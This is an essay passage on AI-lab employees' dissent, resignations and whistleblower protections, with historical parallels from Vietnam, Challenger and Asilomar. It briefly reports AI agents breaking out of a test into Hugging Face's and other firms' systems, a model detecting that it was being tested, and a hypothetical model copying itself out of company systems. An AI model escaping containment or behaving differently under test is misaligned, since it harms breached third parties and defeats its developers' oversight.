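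Thomson calls one part of the process the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to object to the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to state his objections. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right and his colleagues feel that they had given him a fair hearing, while the escalation continued. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits he enjoyed it when his own boss called him his "favorite dove".

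Officials also silenced themselves. An official's most valuable asset was his "effectiveness", a reputation for being worth listening to, and he could lose it by objecting too often. He therefore gave way on one issue to keep his influence on the next, where he faced the same choice. Resigning in protest would have ended his influence. Thomson calls this the effectiveness trap, and says it caught rich and famous men whose place in history was already secure.

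An official who always saves his influence for later never finds out whether he has any. Still, the reasoning behind the trap may be correct in a particular case. Thomson allows that the war might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier.

The White House also used its doubters to calm the public. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had grave misgivings about the war, spent three-quarters of his working days answering critics and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and argued unsuccessfully for a question mark after the title. Some critics similarly say that safety teams mainly make AI companies look respectable.

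### When a threat to leave has force

Hirschman used Thomson's essay in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* to argue that a dissenter with an official role loses power because his colleagues can predict what he will say and discount it in advance. Threatening to resign would restore that power, but only if his colleagues believed him.

Suppose a manager would lose 10 units of value by changing course and 30 if the objector resigned. She should give way only if she thinks the chance of a resignation is above one in three. Each time the objector loses an argument and stays, the manager has reason to lower her estimate of that chance. By the time Ball left, in the autumn of 1966, his colleagues had watched him lose arguments for about two years.

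Employees acting as a group can make a much larger threat. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. Altman was back within five days. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire them, and carrying it out would have left OpenAI with almost no staff. But the employees used this power to restore their chief executive, and they have never used it to demand slower AI development. Many of them also stood to gain at the time from a planned sale of employee shares.

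OpenAI's safety researchers left one at a time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of highly capable AI remained. He said the departures were not coordinated, "just people sort of individually giving up". Fortune also reported that Jan Leike, then the head of alignment, quit that May and wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". Separate departures put little pressure on the company at any one moment, and each removed someone who might have joined a larger protest.

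### The Challenger launch

The engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 came closer to getting their way than Ball ever did. Their employer, the Utah contractor Morton Thiokol, could have stopped the launch by refusing to recommend it.

Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. At ignition, pressure inside the rocket forced the joint slightly open, and the rings had a fraction of a second to spring into the gap before hot gas escaped. After an unusually cold launch in January 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who specialised in the seals, found blackened grease between two rings, which showed that gas had got past the first one. He suspected that the cold had made the rubber too stiff to move in time.

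On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, that a joint failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order" and would kill people. He asked for a team to work on the problem. The company formed one, but shuttle flights continued while its members complained that they could not get the people and equipment they needed.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast in Florida, engineers and managers at three sites discussed the next morning's launch of the space shuttle Challenger by telephone. Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended waiting until the boosters' O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, objected to a new limit on the eve of a launch and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until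 April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a fellow engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through their evidence again. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend launching, without polling the engineers. When they went back on the line and announced the new recommendation, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The next morning Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

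Thomson had noticed that as an issue becomes more sensitive, senior generalists take it over and shut out the experts. This happened at Thiokol within half an hour. One manager, Allan McDonald, who was the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a colleague in Utah signed it. The NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument. A presidential commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed itself against the views of its engineers "to accommodate a major customer".

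The engineers' evidence had looked weaker than it was. The cold flight had damaged the rings, but so had a flight at 75°F, which suggested that temperature didn't matter. That comparison left out the flights with no damage. The commission later compared all 24 earlier flights, which nobody had done for the teleconference. The rings had heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

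#### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the accident and concluded that customer pressure explains too little of the decision to launch. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she traces the decision back to 1981, when the second shuttle flight returned with a damaged O-ring, although the design allowed for no damage. Engineers measured the erosion and calculated that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal. Because there was also a second ring behind the first, they judged the risk acceptable. They accepted later damage that fell within their new limit and extended the limit when damage exceeded it.

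Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Each step followed the rules, and Thiokol's engineers had agreed to the earlier flights. On the night of the teleconference, they were therefore asking NASA to postpone the launch because of a problem they had repeatedly called acceptable. NASA expected numbers and gave little weight to an engineer's unease. Feynman, who served on the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which a player learns little from surviving the first shot. He found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

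Vaughan's account explains why the shuttle kept flying throughout 1985 better than it explains the reversal. Boisjoly had stopped regarding the damage as normal at least six months earlier. The managers abandoned their engineers' advice in half an hour with no new data, which is hard to explain unless the customer's displeasure influenced them.

Boisjoly's case also bears on the argument for staying. He warned his boss of the disaster in a private memo six months before it happened, when he had nothing to gain by exaggerating, and went on working for Thiokol. Staying gave him a last chance to stop the launch, but the company ignored him.

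After the Challenger accident, Roger Boisjoly gave the commission his memos and contradicted his managers in testimony. By his own account, Thiokol then kept him away from NASA and from the redesign of the booster joint. Some colleagues and neighbours shunned him. He went on sick leave that summer with a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress and did not return. His lawsuits against the company failed. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award, and he spent much of his later life lecturing on engineering ethics. Allan McDonald also testified, and Thiokol demoted him, but it put him in charge of the redesign after members of Congress threatened its contracts.

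### Why people say nothing

Silence like that at the end of the teleconference is common at work. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees in several industries. Of these, 85% remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. They often feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a working relationship, and some thought speaking up would achieve nothing. Forty people are too few to establish how common such silence is, but the reasons they gave were mostly mild, which suggests that staff can keep quiet without anyone threatening them.

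In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for expressing opinions one doesn't hold. This misleads others about how many people share their views, so a group can go along with something that most of its members privately reject. Kuran used the idea to explain why the fall of the communist governments of eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including their opponents.

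Whether dissent spreads depends on how many others each person needs to see speaking before she joins in. In a group of ten worried researchers, the first might speak regardless, the second once one other person has spoken, the third once two have, and so on, so that all ten end up speaking. If the second researcher were slightly more cautious and waited for two, the first would speak alone and the other nine would stay silent, although their beliefs would be the same. An outsider who counted only those who spoke would find ten worried people in the first case and one in the second.

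People can also pretend to be more worried than they are. In a company whose leaders talk constantly about extinction, as Anthropic's do, an unworried employee might find it easier to pretend to agree. Kuran's theory therefore gives no reason to assume that insiders who are worried always outnumber those who appear to be.

The events of September 2026 fit the theory fairly well. Within a day of Coxon's resignation, Hubinger and Marks had backed him. Two days after the resignation, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he also thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. They may have held these views for years, but now someone else had spoken out first.

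### The scientists who stopped together

In 1974 a group of biologists persuaded their field to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, telephoned to object that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg was annoyed at first, but after consulting colleagues he found that he could not rule out the danger and postponed the experiment.

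Other laboratories would soon be able to do similar work, so Berg's own restraint was not enough. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories, some of whom were well placed to do these experiments, promised to hold back too. As far as anyone knows, researchers in the field complied.

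About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with a scale of precautions. Low-risk experiments needed ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology, made the scheme a binding condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed the rules as evidence grew that the risks were lower than people had feared.

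Several conditions made this possible. Only a small number of laboratories could do the experiments, and their leading scientists knew one another. Governments paid for most of the work, so an agency could enforce the rules by withholding funding. Little commercial money was at stake. The pause lasted only about seven months and covered a narrow class of experiments, which left everyone plenty of other research to do.

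Some of these conditions were already disappearing. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at public institutions need to act early, because it is too late once corporate scientists dominate a field.

The pause has critics on both sides. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. Others point out that the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, and that self-regulation helped the biologists avoid stricter laws. James Watson, another signatory, came to think the exercise was a waste of time because the danger was imaginary. Fifty years without a known disaster could mean that the precautions worked or that Watson was right.

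The argument from staying doesn't account for what these biologists did. When they thought some of their research might be dangerous, they changed their work but stayed in the field. Berg, for example, gave up the experiment that worried him but kept running his laboratory.

### Pacing the Frontier

AI shares one of the conditions that helped the biologists, since only a few companies can train the most capable models. But investors and customers pay for these companies' work, and a pause would affect their main product. No funding agency can impose a rule on all the companies.

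The closest AI researchers have come to the 1974 letter is "Pacing the Frontier" (28 July 2026). It warned that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The letter asked only that the US government support international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

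The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among their employers, as well as smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. By early August there were 1,324 signatories, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to run his own company. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within about a day.

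Berg's group asked scientists to stop certain work, whereas the AI researchers asked a government to help make it possible for them to slow down later. As The Decoder points out, the AI researchers' text calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and the signatories disagree about what should follow. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools for slowing down as something to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. A company could endorse all of this without changing its immediate plans.

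That is close to what Thomson meant by making dissent feel at home. But the letter may still have helped people who wanted more, because it showed each worried employee that more than a thousand others would say at least this much. In Kuran's terms, that could bring cautious people closer to speaking. Some signatories still felt exposed. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the first day's list, which has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Almost a quarter withheld their names, even though the request was mild and Anthropic's own chief executive had signed it.

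The endorsements also gave critics a standard to hold the companies to. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores accuses technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards governments do not yet require, such as a policy for reporting serious incidents.

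### What made the companies pause

OpenAI did pause some model training that summer, after its agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other firm. Altman said the breach forced the pause and was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also paused some work after its own models' break-ins.

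Staff pressure probably had little direct role in these pauses. OpenAI revealed the breach on 21 July, a week before the letter appeared, and the letter did not ask for a pause. Altman attributes the pauses to the incident. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*, citing a New York Times report, notes that some employees had also warned executives about security and the monitoring of models before the agents escaped. If those warnings described the weaknesses that the agents later exploited, the company failed to act on them until after the damage was done.

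Outsiders were pressing the companies too. In a letter of 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the incidents a "warning shot" and urged the companies to work together on pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Staff may have influenced OpenAI indirectly. Once hundreds of employees had signed, its leaders knew that a pause would be popular with much of the workforce. Employees also supplied the vocabulary. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "pacing", according to a letter she later wrote with two colleagues. Altman soon began talking about the need to "pace the rate of AI development". On 6 September Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". These were real concessions in language, but OpenAI had begun training a more powerful model nine days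 before Pachocki's post.

A similar sequence occurred with the company's ordinary security. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, published in November 2026, cites five people familiar with the matter, who said employees had been telling top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain sensitive information. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. In October, federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

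OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. The complaints also look stronger in hindsight, because somebody in any large company has probably warned about whatever goes wrong, and people tend to forget the warnings that came to nothing. This case is more persuasive because the employees raised the same weakness repeatedly and took it as far as the board.

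### Robinson's account of OpenAI's culture

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years there. He had helped draft its preparedness framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. On 3 October he explained why he left in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that he wrote he was joining "a parade of former colleagues".

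He criticised the method OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He thought the Hugging Face attack was typical of an industry whose staff work with so much speed and flexibility. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, and to use the safety expertise those industries already have. He also called for new science to ensure, before anyone builds more capable models, that they will behave safely when nobody is watching.

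OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes a spokesperson saying "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". There is some evidence for this. Besides the summer's pause, the company had just cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that often ignored instructions. But a company following iterative deployment would also cancel a release after finding a fault, so the reply doesn't address Robinson's complaint that OpenAI waits for failures to occur.

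Vaughan's history supports part of Robinson's argument. An organisation that studies each failure, repairs it and carries on can come to treat failure as routine. The history also suggests that his remedy may not be enough. NASA already had backups, formal reviews and elaborate planning, and its engineers accepted damage to the first O-ring partly because there was a second. The procedures Robinson wants would have to include someone who has the power to stop the work and whom managers could not quickly persuade to give way.

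### Three dismissals

In the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had given private material to an outside safety organisation. Nobody has reported a connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face incident. The letter says that the rules for such an investigation were still being written while it was under way, and that he tried to follow them. Balesni had been talking to people at other companies about limits on models whose reasoning humans cannot monitor, and says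 that senior managers knew. Wang had accidentally opened an executive's email through access she had already asked the company to remove, and says she reported it within minutes.

OpenAI replied that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The researchers' earlier posts count somewhat in the company's favour, because all three had written about the dangers of AI under their own names in September and kept their jobs. Korbak had said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say it. But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to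 safety* (2026) reports that the three think OpenAI may have punished them for working closely with an outside body that can check the company's claims, which is different from posting an opinion.

Whoever is right, a former colleague deciding whether to speak to an outside evaluator has to guess what is allowed, and has just seen three people lose their jobs for breaking rules they say were unclear. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that Wang warned those who remained that "you could be next, without being told why". She urged them to take a stand together. The letter makes a more modest request, that OpenAI state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

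## What leaving and speaking out cost: pay, contracts and law

Frontier AI companies pay researchers partly in shares. The company promises a number of shares when it hires someone, and these vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments, often over four years. Many companies also set a cliff, a minimum period of work before the first instalment vests. Anyone who resigns gives up the shares that have not vested.

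According to self-reported figures cited in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), the median pay of an Anthropic engineer is about $557,000 a year, with between 44% and 57% of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in shares.

Coxon told Axios that employees have to work at Anthropic for six months before their shares vest. He left after four, so he received none. The value of his shares is not public, but if he earned the median, another two months would have brought him half a year's shares, worth about $123,000 to $159,000, on top of his salary. That is three times an engineer's normal rate of earning shares, because the first six months' shares vest all at once. Resigning therefore costs the most just before the vesting date. Coxon still had shares in OpenAI, so he kept some financial stake in the industry.

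Because the company promises a fixed number of shares, the cost of leaving also rises with the share price. Suppose a researcher's shares were worth $1.2 million when she joined and vest evenly over four years. Resigning after two years would cost her $600,000 at the original price, but $3 million if the price had risen fivefold, even if her salary and her opinion of the danger had not changed. The half she keeps would also be worth $3 million, so she may be better able to afford the loss. But employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale.

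### Kokotajlo and the vested shares

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a person to criticise an employer. He refused and so risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

OpenAI's staff held profit participation units, an unusual kind of share that promises a portion of future profits. Vested shares should belong to the employee, but documents that Vox published in May 2024 gave the company power to cancel the vested units of departing employees who would not sign an exit agreement. The company could also bar them from the sales where staff exchanged units for cash. The agreement forbade anyone who signed it to mention that it existed.

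After Vox's reports, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. The company then released most former employees from the agreements. It did so because of bad publicity, not a court order, and Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he refused to sign. The agreements also make it hard to interpret the silence of people who left OpenAI earlier, because some may have had no worries and others may have signed.

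### Visas, references and access

Many researchers at American AI companies hold visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship, most commonly the H-1B. An H-1B holder who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. Gitau and colleagues add that she may lose years of progress towards permanent residence. Resigning is therefore much riskier for her than for a colleague who is an American citizen.

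Bad references are harder to document, because a former manager can give one in a private phone call, and there is little evidence of how often AI companies do this. A safety researcher who resigns is certain to lose the chance to study unreleased models from inside the company, which may have been her main reason for working there. Her knowledge of the company's plans also goes out of date within months, which makes her a less useful witness.

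### A Right to Warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They said ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because these deal with illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

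The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
- They would set up an anonymous process through which current and former staff could take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- They would support a culture of open criticism and let people raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
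- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The commitment on confidential information is the one companies are most likely to resist, because it leaves employees to judge whether the other processes have failed. The signatories tried to limit this risk by accepting that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should use it first.

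### When the danger breaks no law

The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the accounting fraud at Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, and both mainly protect people who report financial wrongdoing. Federal employees have broader protection. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the Whistleblower Protection Act lets them disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. A government engineer who reports a dangerous AI model may therefore have more protection than an engineer at the company that built it.

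Several leading companies have their headquarters in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids employers to punish employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. The section does not cover contractors or reports of serious dangers that are legal, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes, but New York's law covers both.

Coxon warned of a danger that broke no law. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. Because this was a forecast and not a report of a violation, section 1102.5 would have been of little use to him.

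Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has since 1998 protected workers who disclose that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if the danger is legal. But British tribunals have generally taken "likely" to mean more probable than not. A researcher like Nanda, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, might not meet that standard.

### California's SB 53

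LawAI argued that new protections for AI employees in California would be largely redundant unless they covered warnings about danger as well as reports of legal violations. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, protects some employees who give such warnings. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*.

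The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Its special protections cover only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Hubinger and Marks, who lead safety research, might well qualify, but a pretraining researcher such as Coxon probably would not.

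A covered employee may report that her company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage.

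She may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also let her report anonymously internally, send her monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with all directors except any she accuses. If the company punishes her, she can sue, recover her lawyers' fees, and ask a judge for temporary relief while the case continues.

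#### The late amendments

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes that legislators made to answer opponents' concerns. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm.

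Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (San Francisco Public Press) that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection. He reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, indicated in an interview that he could not recall key details of the changes. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still credits the law with giving employees a secure channel and requiring companies to tell them their rights.

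Excluding contractors matters because, as LawAI points out, AI companies often use them for safety work such as red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Narrow definitions have already left some whistleblowers in finance unprotected. Gitau and colleagues report that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the person worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company itself. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covered contractors' employees.

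Winshell's word "illusion" is too strong. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which used to be voluntary, so a company that breaks its own framework now breaks the law. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports that violation, including a pretraining researcher. When a danger breaks no rule, however, SB 53 protects only the safety staff who warn of it.

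The number of people who have used these protections is not yet known. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year.

### The European rules

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act, starting on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025.

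The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants, former staff and colleagues who help someone to report. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they may report to an authority without telling their employer first. They may also go public if an authority fails to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

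But her report must still concern a breach. The directive defines breaches fairly broadly, including acts that defeat a rule's purpose and breaches that are very likely but have not happened yet. The AI Act generally does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market. But it does require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from development, so lawyers could disagree about whether a dangerous training run is a breach. The national laws that implement the directive mainly help people who work in the EU. An employee in San Francisco could probably report to the AI Office, but she could not count on European law to protect her job.

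### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide, whatever their role, who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill does not set a minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify.

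They could take these reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress, or to someone inside the company with authority to act. If the company retaliated, they would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not decide the case within 180 days, they could go to federal court and ask for a jury. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs. An employment contract could not waive these rights or require private arbitration.

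Gitau and colleagues support the bill but think the words "failure to appropriately respond" could undermine it. An employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The company could answer that it had set up a committee or run extra tests, and a court would have to decide whether that response was appropriate. They want Congress to delete the phrase, which the law for federal employees does not contain.

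The bill also would not stop companies from using restrictive agreements. A company could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against a protected report, but an employee who didn't know that might never make one. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, about agreements that could discourage staff from contacting federal authorities. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. A commission rule already forbids companies to impede reports to it, whether or not anyone was deterred, and Gitau and colleagues want the same rule for AI. SB 53 similarly forbids companies to enter into contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures.

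#### Where the bill stands

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* records that 22 groups wrote in favour of the bill to the chairman of the committee with jurisdiction over it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The original bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

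Lawmakers were still negotiating the final defence bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither measure passes before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers.

### A researcher who fears a lawful training run

Suppose a pretraining researcher learns that her company is about to start its largest training run. The company has met its legal duties and followed its published safety framework. But its last model detected when it was being tested, so she thinks that nobody can predict how the next one will behave and that starting now is reckless. She wants to warn someone outside the company.

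| Law | Does it cover her? | Does her warning qualify? | Whom could she tell outside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's section 1102.5 | Yes | No, because she is not reporting a violation | Government agencies, but only about violations |
| SB 53 | Probably not, because she does not manage safety risks | It might, if she were covered | The state attorney general or a federal authority |
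| EU directive | Yes, if she works in the EU | Probably not, unless she can identify a breach | National authorities or the AI Office, and the public in some cases |
| Federal bill, if it passes | Yes | Possibly | A regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or Congress |

Under SB 53 and the federal bill, an employee's protection would depend largely on how courts read the word "specific". Courts that apply the same standard to federal employees have asked how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A judge might consider a 10% chance of everyone dying within ten years remote or speculative, even though the harm could not be more serious. An employee would have a better case if she described a particular mechanism, such as test results suggesting that the new model could copy itself out of the company's systems. Sayidali and colleagues point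 out that courts have not required people to wait for a catastrophe before they speak.

Her position improves if the company has skipped a safety test that its framework requires. She could then report a violation of SB 53 and rely on section 1102.5, even if the danger is no greater than before.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee who takes her warning to the press or the public, and neither lists outside safety organisations among the people she may tell. That gap is relevant to the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, after at least one report that they had given private material to such an organisation. "A Right to Warn" had asked that employees be able to raise concerns with an independent organisation, among others, but American lawmakers have not adopted the idea. Gitau and colleagues note that the federal bill also would not clearly protect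 outside evaluators from retaliation if they test a company's model under an unpaid partnership, because they are neither employees nor contractors of the company.

### What companies may want to keep secret

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A training method can take years to develop, and a rival could copy it within weeks of a leak. A description of a weakness in a company's security would help someone steal its models. Records of tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain the answers the company is trying to keep from the public. Staff may also discuss their doubts more honestly if they don't expect to read the discussion in a newspaper.

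Lawmakers have accepted much of this case. SB 53 lets companies redact the safety documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it exempts employees' reports to the attorney general from public records requests. People who fear an AI race have another reason to be careful, because a leaked method could speed up a less cautious competitor, much as Fuchs's information sped up the Soviet bomb.

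These are reasons to send sensitive information to an official who can keep it secret, and to think hard before publishing it, but they do not justify non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI's agreement would have barred a former employee from calling the company reckless even if she relied only on public facts and so revealed no secret.

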